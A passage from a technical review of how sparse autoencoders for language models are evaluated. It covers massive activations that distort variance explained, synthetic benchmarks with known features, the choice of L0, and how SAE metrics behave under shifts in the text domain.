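| Only the share falls | 0.80 | 0.20 | 96.0% |
| Only the content error doubles | 0.97 | 0.40 | 98.8% |
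| Content error doubles and the share rises | 0.99 | 0.40 | 99.6% |

A harmless change in PC1's share lowers the score by 3.4 percentage points, while doubling the content error lowers it by only 0.6. In the last row, the score improves even though the SAE misses twice as much outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan tested a released SAE for Pythia-160M on the same kind of text, first in chunks of 128 tokens and then in contexts of 2,049. PC1's share fell from 87.6% to 33.0%, presumably because massive activations occur at only a few positions per context, so they are rarer in longer contexts. Content FVU fell slightly, from 0.194 to 0.178, even though total FVU rose about fivefold, from 0.024 to 0.119.

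A change in the model can have a similar effect. Some versions of DINOv2 have extra tokens, called registers, where the model can store intermediate results instead of using parts of the image. Total FVU was 0.013 for SAEs trained on the ordinary model and 0.43 for SAEs trained on one version with registers, but content FVU rose only from 0.34 to 0.44. Most of the difference in total FVU came from PC1's share of the variance, which was 96% in the ordinary model and 4% in the version with registers. The rise in FVU after pruning Gemma 3 1B is ambiguous for the same reason, because pruning may have made the SAE fit worse or may have weakened the massive activations.

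### Excluding the first token, normalising and filtering

Massive activations often occur on the first token, so the simplest correction is to exclude that token from the evaluation. Delisle and Tan recomputed PC1 after excluding it.

| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | PC1's share, first token excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start-of-text token | 98.2% | 91.3% |
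| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Excluding the first token works for Llama-3.1-8B because its massive activations are concentrated on the special token that marks the start of a text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, enough of them occur on later tokens to keep PC1 dominant after the first token is excluded. Even for Llama, if the researcher omits the start-of-text token, PC1 still explains 91.3% of the variance after the first position is excluded, which suggests that later tokens develop massive activations in its absence. Two evaluations of the same SAE could therefore give very different scores if one library adds the token automatically and the other doesn't.

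Normalising every activation to the same length keeps all the tokens but prevents a very long activation from counting for more than an ordinary one. Delisle and Tan measured one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, which normalise their inputs, on the same text with and without this step. Content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU at the original scale, but only 1.03 times after normalisation.

Normalisation makes the total score more informative, but it does not necessarily produce a better SAE. Delisle and Tan also trained new SAEs on normalised activations and then converted the reconstructions back to the original scale. Compared with training without normalisation, content FVU barely changed for GPT-2 (from 0.137 to 0.138) but rose from 0.32 to 0.47 for Qwen-2.5-7B.

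A third option is to filter out activations with extreme lengths. Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, was trained this way, and its SAEs fail badly when an evaluation includes those activations. On one middle-layer SAE for Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan found a content FVU of 20.8 on all tokens, far worse than a constant guess, and 0.34 after removing the longest 0.8% of activations. The same filtering raised total FVU from 0.23 to 0.33, so total FVU was better on the data where the SAE was failing.

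### Why the most important latents differ between training runs

Massive activations also affect which latents appear to matter. Researchers often rank latents by ablation, setting each one to zero and measuring how much the model's prediction loss rises. Delisle and Tan trained each SAE several times from different random starting weights, then checked whether the 50 highest-ranked latents in one run had a match in another. They counted two latents as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five models with a dominant PC1, only 4% to 13% of the top 50 had a match, compared with 47% to 63% of the whole dictionary. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 explains a smaller share of the variance, 87% and 92% of the top 50 had a match.

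Their explanation is that a TopK SAE can build the same component in infinitely many ways. For example, one latent pointing along PC1 could reproduce the PC1 component exactly, but so could two latents that each point 80° away from PC1 on opposite sides, because their sideways parts cancel. TopK training does not favor any one of these solutions, so each run arrives at a different one.

The two-latent solution also explains the high rankings. Deleting both latents gives a squared error of *a*², but deleting only one gives about 8.3*a*², because the sideways part of the other no longer cancels. Each latent therefore looks extremely important when deleted alone. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two of the Pythia models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways part of each top-ranked latent and still got 88% to 100% of the rise in loss from deleting the whole latent.

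An L1 penalty resolves the ambiguity, because a single latent along PC1 needs the smallest total activation. When Delisle and Tan added this penalty to TopK training on GPT-2, the share of top-50 latents with a match rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 and content FVU both changed by less than 1%, so neither metric would have distinguished the dictionaries.

### Removing the direction before encoding

Delisle and Tan propose a remedy they call bypass. They compute PC1 from the training activations and subtract each activation's component along it. The SAE encodes and reconstructs what remains. They then add the original component back, so the language model still receives the massive activations it depends on. This requires keeping one extra number per token, in addition to the active latents.

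Bypass makes the ranking far more stable. In the models where top-ranked latents had been less reproducible than other latents, the share of top-ranked latents with a match rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Bypass also frees latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B had used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

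The gains in reconstruction are large only for Qwen-2.5-7B, where content FVU fell by 33.9% and delta loss by 43.8%. In the other eight models with full results, content FVU fell by 0.8% to 4.9% and delta loss by 0.6% to 10.6%. Part of the improvement comes from the extra number that the bypass SAEs use. When Delisle and Tan compensated by giving them one latent fewer, Qwen kept 99.4% of its improvement in content FVU, while GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B kept between 68% and 80%. The average accuracy of classifiers built on 20 latents differed by less than one percentage point between the two kinds of SAE.

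Most of the content error therefore has some other cause. The standard SAEs left 12% to 33% of the content variance unexplained, and in most models bypass barely lowered that. The SAEs still did better than principal component analysis with the same number of coefficients, so they had learned more than the directions of high variance.

Total FVU is just as misleading with bypass. The Qwen SAE with bypass has a total FVU of 0.0002 but a content FVU of 0.22. Computing content FVU corrects the problem without retraining and requires only the activations and an estimate of PC1. That estimate needs checking on shifted data. Delisle and Tan estimate PC1 from the training activations, so if a fine-tuned model or an unusual corpus has a different dominant direction, removing the old one would leave the new one in the score.

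## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

Content FVU is a fairer measure of reconstruction than total FVU, but neither measures whether an SAE's latents match the features the model uses. Since a real model's true features are unknown, researchers construct activations from features they have chosen, train an SAE on the activations alone, and compare its latents with those features. They can then test whether SAEs that score well have found the chosen features.

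### How SynthSAEBench constructs an activation

Many earlier experiments of this kind had fewer than ten features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384, each with a known direction in a 768-dimensional space. Because there are 21 times as many features as dimensions, the directions overlap. The absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages about 0.15.

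The features' firing rates follow a power law, from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest. A hierarchy covers 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, each with one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can fire only if its parent does, and two children of the same parent cannot fire together, just as an animal cannot be both a dog and a bird.

Drawing one activation takes four steps:

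1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution, with slight correlations between features. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold that depends on its firing rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is about 1.64.
2. Give each present feature a random strength, on average between 4 and 5.
3. Remove any feature whose parent is absent. If several children of one parent are present, keep one at random. Scale each child's strength according to its parent's. (The probabilities in the first step are higher than the target rates, to make up for these removals.)
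4. Multiply each remaining feature's direction by its strength, add up the results and add a small constant vector.

An average activation contains about 34 features, and the SAE receives only their sum. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, far fewer than the number of features, because they expect SAEs for real models to be too narrow as well.

### One score for directions and one for timing

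The first ground-truth score, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), measures whether the latents point in the right directions. An algorithm pairs latents with features one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible, and MCC is the average over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here *L* is the number of latents, *N* is the number of features, and *w* and *d* are unit vectors giving the directions of a latent and a feature, respectively.

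The second score, F1, measures how well a latent detects the feature whose direction is most similar to its own. Precision (*P*) is the share of the latent's activations on which the feature is present, and recall (*R*) is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent activates. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later used both scores to check task-based metrics.

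MCC and F1 can move in opposite directions. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature more variable, MCC rose and F1 fell for every design. Their explanation is that very strong occurrences of a feature make its direction easier to learn, while very weak ones are hard to distinguish from interference from other features.

### Good reconstruction without the right features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45. The designs ranked differently on reconstruction than on feature recovery. Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each activation from only the first 128, 512 or 2,048 latents, had the highest MCC and F1 but explained relatively little variance. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each latent's contribution before choosing the next, explained the most variance but scored poorly on both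 ground-truth measures. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs had similar results, which fell between those of the other two.

To find out how Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 1,536 down to 256 while keeping the number of features the same. Fewer dimensions make the features overlap more. As overlap grew, variance explained fell in the other designs but rose in Matching Pursuit SAEs, even though their MCC and F1 fell. When many directions overlap, a flexible search can apparently find a combination of latents that fits the activation without identifying the features in it.

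Stronger correlations between features had a similar but smaller effect. Variance explained rose in most designs, and F1 fell slightly. In both tests, changing the data moved reconstruction and recovery in opposite directions. But each SAE was newly trained on the altered data, so the results don't show how an existing SAE would respond.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking from a separate run on the same benchmark. The paper's recovery score takes each feature's highest cosine similarity with any latent and averages these values across features.

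| Design | Variance explained, *k* = 20 | Recovery, *k* = 20 | Variance explained, *k* = 100 | Recovery, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

As in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's run, high variance explained can accompany poor recovery, so its absolute value is misleading. The BatchTopK SAE with *k* = 100 explains 89% of the variance but has a recovery score below 0.5. Sorting the eight SAEs by variance explained does give the same order as sorting them by recovery, except that two neighbours are swapped. Matryoshka comes last on both, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that it had the best latents. The two runs used different training settings and different recovery scores, and it isn't clear which of these accounts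 for the conflict.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision, as one would expect when more latents activate. No SAE had an average F1 above about 0.88 at any L0, whereas logistic regression, trained with labels to detect the 4,096 most common features, reached 0.974. The labels are a large advantage, but the result shows that the activations contain enough information to detect these features almost perfectly.

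### Training with too few or too many active latents

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value for a given dataset, and that an SAE trained with a different value learns the wrong latents. SAE papers usually treat L0 as a free choice, traded off against reconstruction error.

Their simplest experiment has five features with perpendicular directions, of which two are present on average. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features exactly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. It moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 tended not to occur with the others, their latents acquired a negative amount of its direction. The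 latents did not mix features when there was no correlation.

A latent that mixes two features can partly make up for a second latent that the SAE can't use because of its sparsity limit. For example, suppose features A and B have perpendicular directions and strength 1. A occurs alone on 20% of inputs, B alone on 20%, both together on 40% and neither on 20%. The SAE has two latents but can use only one per input.

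| Dictionary | Error, A alone | Error, B alone | Error, both | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent for A, one for B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| One latent halfway between A and B, one for B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove for a two-feature model that the correct dictionary does not minimise MSE when the SAE's L0 is too low. It isn't even a local minimum, so training moves away from it. They also ran a larger experiment with 50 features, of which 11 are present on average. They trained an SAE with an L0 of 5 and compared it with one they had built from the true features and restricted to the same L0. The trained SAE had an MSE of 2.73, against 4.88 for the correct one. The wrong SAE would therefore look better on a plot of L0 against reconstruction error, the usual way to compare SAEs.

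Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but it did less damage. In the 50-feature experiment, many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, whereas every latent was affected at an L0 of 5. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the right features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 did not fully recover. The run in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* fits this pattern, since every design recovered features better with *k* = 100 than with *k* = 20, even though the true average of 34 is closer to 20.

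The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. When the SAE had 25 latents for the 50 features, it learned the best latents at an L0 of about 7.6, which is the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input. Even then, the latents contained parts of features that had no latent of their own.

The correct L0 for a real model is unknown, but the similarity between latents gives an indirect sign of it, because latents that have absorbed parts of the same features point in more similar directions. In the synthetic data, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of latents was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers built on a few latents also worked best near that point. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would be too low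 by this measure. But similarity can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better for ruling out low values than for identifying the best one.

A mixed latent also makes an SAE more fragile when the data change. Suppose new data in the A and B example contain A alone on 60% of inputs, B alone on 20%, and never both. The mixed dictionary's MSE rises from 0.10 to 0.30, while the correct dictionary's falls from 0.40 to 0. The SAE that looked better on the training data is now much worse, even though both features appeared in that data and only their combination has changed.

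### Testing on combinations withheld from training

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tested this kind of shift. They constructed data with between 50 and 10,000 features, typically with ten present at a time, each with a random strength between 0 and 1. A random matrix compressed the features into fewer dimensions, for example 100 features into 47 dimensions. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in training, and only with features from the second half in testing. Training examples without feature 1 could include any of the other features, so the test contained no new features.

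To tell whether the dictionary or the encoder was at fault when an SAE failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced the encoder with FISTA, one of the older methods that run a new search for each activation:

$$h^{*} = \arg\min_{h}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_{\text{dec}}\,h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$$

FISTA repeatedly adjusts every entry of the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks the entries and sets small ones to zero. Because it has no trained weights, it can't have learned which features usually occur together. It needs a dictionary, which can come from the SAE, from the true features or from DL-FISTA, a classical method that alternates between running FISTA and updating the dictionary.

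The recovery score here is also called MCC, but unlike the MCC in SynthSAEBench, it correlates the entries in the code with the true strengths of the features, so either a bad dictionary or a bad encoder lowers it.

| Dictionary | How the code is computed | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by the SAE | The SAE's encoder | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by the SAE | FISTA | About 0.15–0.4 |
| Learned by DL-FISTA | FISTA | About 0.75–0.95, falling to 0.3 with 10,000 features |
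| True features | FISTA | At least 0.95 |

With the true dictionary, MCC stayed at or above 0.83 on the withheld combinations. A classifier trained on the codes to detect whether feature 1's strength exceeded 0.5 was still about 97% accurate on those combinations. The activations therefore contain enough information to identify features in new combinations. DL-FISTA did about as well on withheld combinations as on familiar ones, even where its dictionary was poor, while the SAEs did clearly worse on the withheld ones.

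### Whether the encoder or the dictionary fails

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because replacing the encoder barely helped. With 100 features, DL-FISTA's directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9 with the true ones, and most SAEs scored well below that. With 5,000 features, neither method scored much above 0.2 to 0.35. The directions already had the right lengths, and adjusting them further made no difference.

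The encoder fails as well. With ten of 5,000 features present, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 latents, of which 0.9% were correct. The TopK SAE activated the right number, but only 3% of them were correct. FISTA did somewhat better on the same dictionaries once Barin-Pacela and colleagues tuned λ. In one case MCC rose from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the score with the true dictionary.

TopK was an exception when there were few features, because its dictionary was good and its encoder was the weaker part. With 100 features, its directions had an average similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA on its dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on the withheld combinations, but only about half of the latents its own encoder selected were correct.

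A more powerful encoder would not necessarily solve the problem. In a test with three features in two dimensions, the training data included features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. An SAE with an extra encoder layer identified the features almost perfectly on the training pairs. When features 1 and 3 appeared together, it assigned every activation to one of the training pairs.

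These SAEs may be weaker than those in normal use. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained them on at most 100,000 activations, compared with 200 million in SynthSAEBench. More data did not seem to help within that range. The TopK and ReLU SAEs levelled off at an MCC of 0.35 to 0.45, and the JumpReLU SAE got worse. But in the smaller experiments the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated around 90% of their latents, so their L0 was far too high. Some of their bad directions could come from the wrong L0 rather than a general weakness of SAEs. The experiment measured recovery and classification but not reconstruction, so it leaves open whether variance explained would have revealed the failure.

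### The geometry each encoder assumes

In the experiments so far, every feature has been a single direction. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, study features with other shapes. They start from the region of activation space where a latent is active. For the latent to represent one concept, this region must contain all activations with that concept and no others. The encoder's design limits the shape the region can have.

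In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which use a threshold, each latent is active on everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the design assumes that a flat boundary can separate each concept from the others. This assumption fails for a concept surrounded by others, because any latent that is active on the whole concept is also active on some of its neighbours.

Apart from the effect of biases, a TopK SAE selects latents by an activation's direction, not its length. Its boundaries can be more complicated, but it assumes that concepts differ in angle. With a fixed *K*, it also assumes that every concept needs the same number of latents.

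Hindupur and colleagues tested both assumptions on synthetic clusters, each representing a concept. They report in a summary of the work, *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (2025), that ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had low F1 scores on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. In a second test, the clusters occupied different numbers of dimensions. TopK SAEs had a high MSE on clusters that occupied more than *K* dimensions, while ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs partly adapted by activating more latents.

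Hindupur and colleagues also designed an SAE called SpaDE, whose latents respond to an activation's distance from a learned point. The number of active latents can vary. SpaDE did well on both tests, but they had designed it for exactly these two properties. The stronger result is that the same data can suit one encoder and not another. If new data contain concepts with a different geometry, two SAEs that performed equally well on the training data could respond differently.

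### Where real activations may differ

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe SynthSAEBench as a lower-bound test. Its features are linear and sparse, as SAEs assume, so a design that fails there is very unlikely to work on a real model. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, but it still depends on the benchmark's settings, and nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how much they overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also acknowledge that real networks may have properties they haven't thought to include. Activations in the benchmark have an average length of 28 with a standard deviation of 5, so it lacks the massive activations known to occur in real models, and they can't distort its variance explained.

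The test with withheld combinations has no counterpart on real text either, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could only compare methods on ordinary text classification, without distribution shift. On Gemma 2 2B, classifiers were 95.8% accurate with DL-FISTA's codes and 94.6% with a TopK SAE's. The two methods rank in the same order as on the synthetic data, but the gap is small.

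Real features may not be single directions. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle in a plane. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a standard SAE can capture such a shape with a group of latents whose directions span the space containing it. The MCC in SynthSAEBench pairs each latent with one direction, so it cannot measure how well such a group captures the shape.

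## Controlled experiments that change the text

With real text, a researcher can train two SAEs on different corpora, keep everything else the same, and run each SAE on both corpora. Any difference between the two SAEs must then come from the training text or from chance.

### Two SAEs, each tested on both texts

Researchers ran a test of this kind on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. They trained one SAE on the Pile and another on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Both SAEs have 32,768 latents, use ReLU with an L1 penalty, and were trained on 400 million tokens at the same middle layer. The researchers also wrapped the Pile texts in the model's chat format, so both SAEs were trained on the special tokens that introduce each turn.

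| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Variance explained | Delta loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.280 | 97.1% |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 75.4% | 0.502 | 95.1% |
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 81.2% | 0.390 | 96.2% |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.616 | 93.7% |

On chats, the Pile SAE uses 12 more latents per token than on the Pile and still explains 5.4 percentage points less of the variance. Its delta loss rises by 79%, but loss recovered falls by only two points. Someone who saw loss recovered alone would probably conclude that the SAE transfers well.

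The mismatch comes from the denominator of loss recovered, which is the rise in loss from replacing the activations with zeros. Dividing delta loss by the share of loss not recovered puts this denominator at about 9.7 on the Pile and 10.2 on chats. At that size, an extra 0.1 of loss lowers the score by only about one percentage point, so even a large relative increase in delta loss looks small.

Comparing the two SAEs on the same text avoids this and several other problems, because the variance and the model's normal loss are then the same for both. On chats, the Pile SAE's squared error is 30% higher than the chat SAE's, even though it uses more latents per token (75 versus 57). On the Pile, the chat SAE's squared error is 35% higher than the Pile SAE's, and its delta loss is more than twice as high.

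The chat SAE also serves as a control for the rise in delta loss. It explains about as much variance on chats as the Pile SAE does on the Pile, but its delta loss is 0.390, compared with 0.280. So about half of the Pile SAE's rise from 0.280 to 0.502 appears even in an SAE trained on chats, and only the other half seems to come from training on the Pile instead of chats. This split is rough because the SAEs differ in L0.

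The researchers trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model, again one per corpus. Each explained about 80% of the variance on its own text, but this time delta loss was lower on chats (0.159) than on the Pile (0.274). How much a given error raises the loss evidently depends on both the model and the text.

Variance explained differs between domains even without a shift. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with the same recipe and tested each on held-out text from its own domain. Variance explained was 0.680 for web text, 0.667 for mathematics and 0.716 for Python code. The gap between mathematics and code is almost as large as the Pile SAE's drop on chats. A drop of 0.05 between two corpora is therefore weak evidence of a bad fit unless an SAE trained on the second corpus does better there, as one did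 in the Qwen test.

The Qwen test is small, with one half-billion-parameter model, one SAE per corpus, and scores averaged over 20 texts of 2,048 tokens. Each SAE did better on text from its own corpus by all four metrics, so the direction of the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The exact effect sizes are less certain, because another random initialization or another 20 texts would change them.

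### Reconstructing one direction

The same researchers then asked how well each SAE captures a direction that matters to the chat model. Take the average activation at the end of harmful requests and subtract the average at the end of harmless ones. The result, *r*, is a direction closely tied to whether the model refuses. Passing every activation through the SAE before averaging gives the SAE's version of it:

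$$\hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\left(\mathbb{E}\,[f(x_{\text{harmful}})] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(x_{\text{harmless}})]\right)$$

The decoder bias cancels, so $\hat{r}$ is a sum of latent directions, each weighted by the difference in how strongly its latent activates on the two kinds of request. The researchers ranked the latents by the size of this difference, kept the top *k*, and used linear regression to find the combination of those *k* directions closest to *r*. They measured failure as the squared distance between *r* and this combination, divided by the squared length of *r*.

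A single latent from the chat SAE came closer to *r* than the top 32 latents from the Pile SAE combined. The chat SAE's top latents were also easier to interpret. Its highest-ranked latent activates at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's highest-ranked latent often activates at the end of the chatbot's own replies. Its second-ranked latent activates on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

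The comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the 32 latents with the largest difference in activation aren't necessarily the best 32 for rebuilding *r*. A more thorough search might find a smaller set in the Pile SAE. The test also covers only one direction, estimated from 64 pairs of requests. Still, the measured gap is far larger than the standard metrics suggest.

Those metrics miss it because they average over all tokens. Suppose one token in 1,000 comes at the end of a harmful request, and the SAE explains ten percentage points less variance on those tokens than it should. If all tokens have similar variance, the overall score falls by only 0.01 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the Pile SAE formed no specific latent for harmful requests because the Pile contains a lot of text about harmful things but few harmful instructions. The Pile SAE's closest latent to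 *r* seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general.

The training text mattered more than the model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations on chats reconstructed *r* better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations on the Pile.

### One SAE on chemistry, Russian and diplomacy

Keeping the SAE fixed and changing only the test text shows how the metrics respond to different kinds of shift. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a BatchTopK SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. It had an average of 50 active latents during training, and they then converted it to fixed thresholds so L0 could vary. They tested this SAE and one of the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B on chemistry text, general Russian text and United Nations debates.

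| Text | Qwen: variance explained | Qwen: L0 | Qwen: loss with SAE | Llama: variance explained | Llama: L0 | Llama: loss with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.719 | 50 | 2.385 | 0.672 | 55 | 2.599 |
| UN debates | 0.693 | 56 | 2.464 | 0.668 | 55 | 2.350 |
| Chemistry | 0.571 | 47 | 0.935 | 0.551 | 52 | 1.208 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 57 | 4.716 | 0.657 | 54 | 2.538 |

The Qwen SAE explains less variance on chemistry and Russian than on general text. Its L0 falls on chemistry but rises on Russian, and both changes are possible because the SAE uses a threshold to decide which features are active.

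L0 is a poor guide to the size of the problem as well as its direction. The Qwen SAE has almost the same L0 on UN debates (56) as on Russian (57), but it explains 0.693 of the variance on UN debates and 0.455 on Russian. In the six other languages that Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues tested, variance explained ranged from 0.568 on Dutch down to 0.348 on Japanese, while L0 stayed between 48 and 58. A researcher who used L0 to detect unfamiliar text would see it change by at most 16% on any of these corpora, even on Japanese, where the SAE leaves almost two thirds of the variance unexplained.

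Variance explained drops by only 0.015 on Russian text for the Llama Scope SAE, compared with 0.264 for the Qwen SAE, so Russian isn't hard for every SAE. But the two SAEs come from different models and different training runs, and we can't tell from this experiment how much each difference contributes to the gap.

Some of the Qwen SAE's drop could also come from a change in how the activations' variance is distributed. In a middle layer of the same model, Delisle and Tan found that one direction held nearly all the variance. The SAE's score of only 0.719 on general text suggests that this direction is weaker in the later layer used here, or that processing the activations reduced its influence. But if the direction still holds a modest share of the variance, a smaller share on Russian text would lower the score by itself.

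### Why a low loss on chemistry is not good news

With the Qwen SAE in place, the model's prediction loss is 0.935 on chemistry and 2.385 on general text. These appear to be raw losses, which aren't comparable between corpora, so the much lower loss on chemistry may not mean that the SAE works better there.

The paper doesn't list the model's loss without an SAE, so delta loss is unknown, but its other results give a minimum. When Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues later improved the reconstruction on each domain, the loss on chemistry fell from 0.935 to 0.767. The original SAE must therefore have added at least 0.168 to the loss, unless the model predicts text better with the improved reconstruction than with its original activations. The same subtraction gives minimums of 0.185 on UN debates and 2.656 on Russian.

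The SAE's minimum damage is nearly the same on chemistry and UN debates, although raw loss is much lower on chemistry (0.935 against 2.464). The actual damage could be larger than the minimum on either, so we don't know on which it is greater.

### A second SAE trained on the first one's error

The improved reconstruction comes from a method called SAE Boost. It leaves the original SAE unchanged and trains a second, much smaller one on text from the new domain. The second SAE reads the same activation *x*, but its target is the error that the first SAE leaves behind:

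$$e = x - \hat{x}, \qquad \hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right), \qquad x \approx \hat{x} + \hat{e}$$

The second SAE has 1,024 latents, with about five active at a time. It trains on a billion tokens from the domain. It has no decoder bias, so it adds nothing to the reconstruction when none of its latents is active. The table compares it with full fine-tuning, which keeps training all of the original SAE's weights on the new domain. Each cell gives variance explained, with L0 in brackets.

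| Domain | Original SAE | With second SAE | Fully fine-tuned SAE | Fully fine-tuned SAE on general text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0.571 (47) | 0.716 (52) | 0.837 (50) | 0.448 (95) |
| Russian | 0.455 (57) | 0.725 (62) | 0.829 (50) | 0.517 (66) |
| UN debates | 0.693 (56) | 0.774 (61) | 0.850 (50) | 0.515 (81) |

Adding five active latents per token removes half of the unexplained variance on Russian, a third on chemistry and a quarter on UN debates. Both scores in each comparison use the same text, so a different baseline can't explain these gains. The error on the new domains must therefore have contained a good deal of regular structure that a small set of directions could capture.

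The most likely explanation is that the original dictionary lacked latents for the domain, and several findings support it. The second SAE is barely active on general text, where it raises L0 by at most one and changes variance explained by at most 0.002. Its directions also have little in common with the original ones. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues compared each of five chemistry latents with the three most similar latents in the original dictionary. The closest matches for a latent about hydrogen chemistry concerned personal relationships, applications of compounds and synthetic processes. Those for a latent about oxygen concerned numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk.

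The gain also isn't specific to SAE Boost. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues added 1,024 latents directly to the original dictionary and trained only those. This scored slightly higher than SAE Boost on chemistry and Russian (0.726 and 0.741), at a higher L0. Copying in the 1,024 latents that changed most during full fine-tuning raised the scores only to 0.590 and 0.505.

Even so, the size of the gain doesn't measure how many features the original SAE lacked. Any SAE leaves some error, so a second SAE trained on general text might also improve the score on general text, and only the difference between the two gains would be specific to the domain. The second SAE also has its own encoder, so some of its latents may detect directions that the original dictionary could express but the original encoder failed to select. And because it trains on errors, some latents may only correct the original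 SAE's systematic errors, without representing anything in the language model.

Checking only the domain score can also miss damage on other text. When Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues trained the second SAE on fewer than 100 million tokens, adding it lowered variance explained on general text by up to 31%. This loss almost disappeared after about 200 million tokens, but someone who stopped training as soon as the domain score looked good could have missed it.

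### Fine-tuning moves the problem to general text

Full fine-tuning scores highest of these methods on the new domain, reaching 0.850 on UN debates against 0.774 for SAE Boost. But its score on general text, which is now out of distribution for the fine-tuned SAE, drops from 0.719 to 0.515, and L0 there rises from 50 to 81.

The fine-tuned chemistry SAE is further evidence that L0 does not consistently rise or fall under distribution shift. The original SAE's L0 fell slightly when it moved from general text to chemistry. The chemistry SAE's L0 nearly doubled, to 95, when it moved the other way, and its variance explained fell to 0.448. On general text, the chemistry SAE uses almost twice as many latents as the original SAE, but its reconstruction is much worse.

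All three fine-tuned SAEs explain more variance on their own domain than the original SAE did on general text, at the same L0 of 50. A narrower corpus is less varied, so the same number of latents can cover more of it. Part of a specialised SAE's advantage therefore comes from reconstructing easier data, which matters when evaluating SAEs trained on one domain from the start.

### SAEs trained on one domain alone

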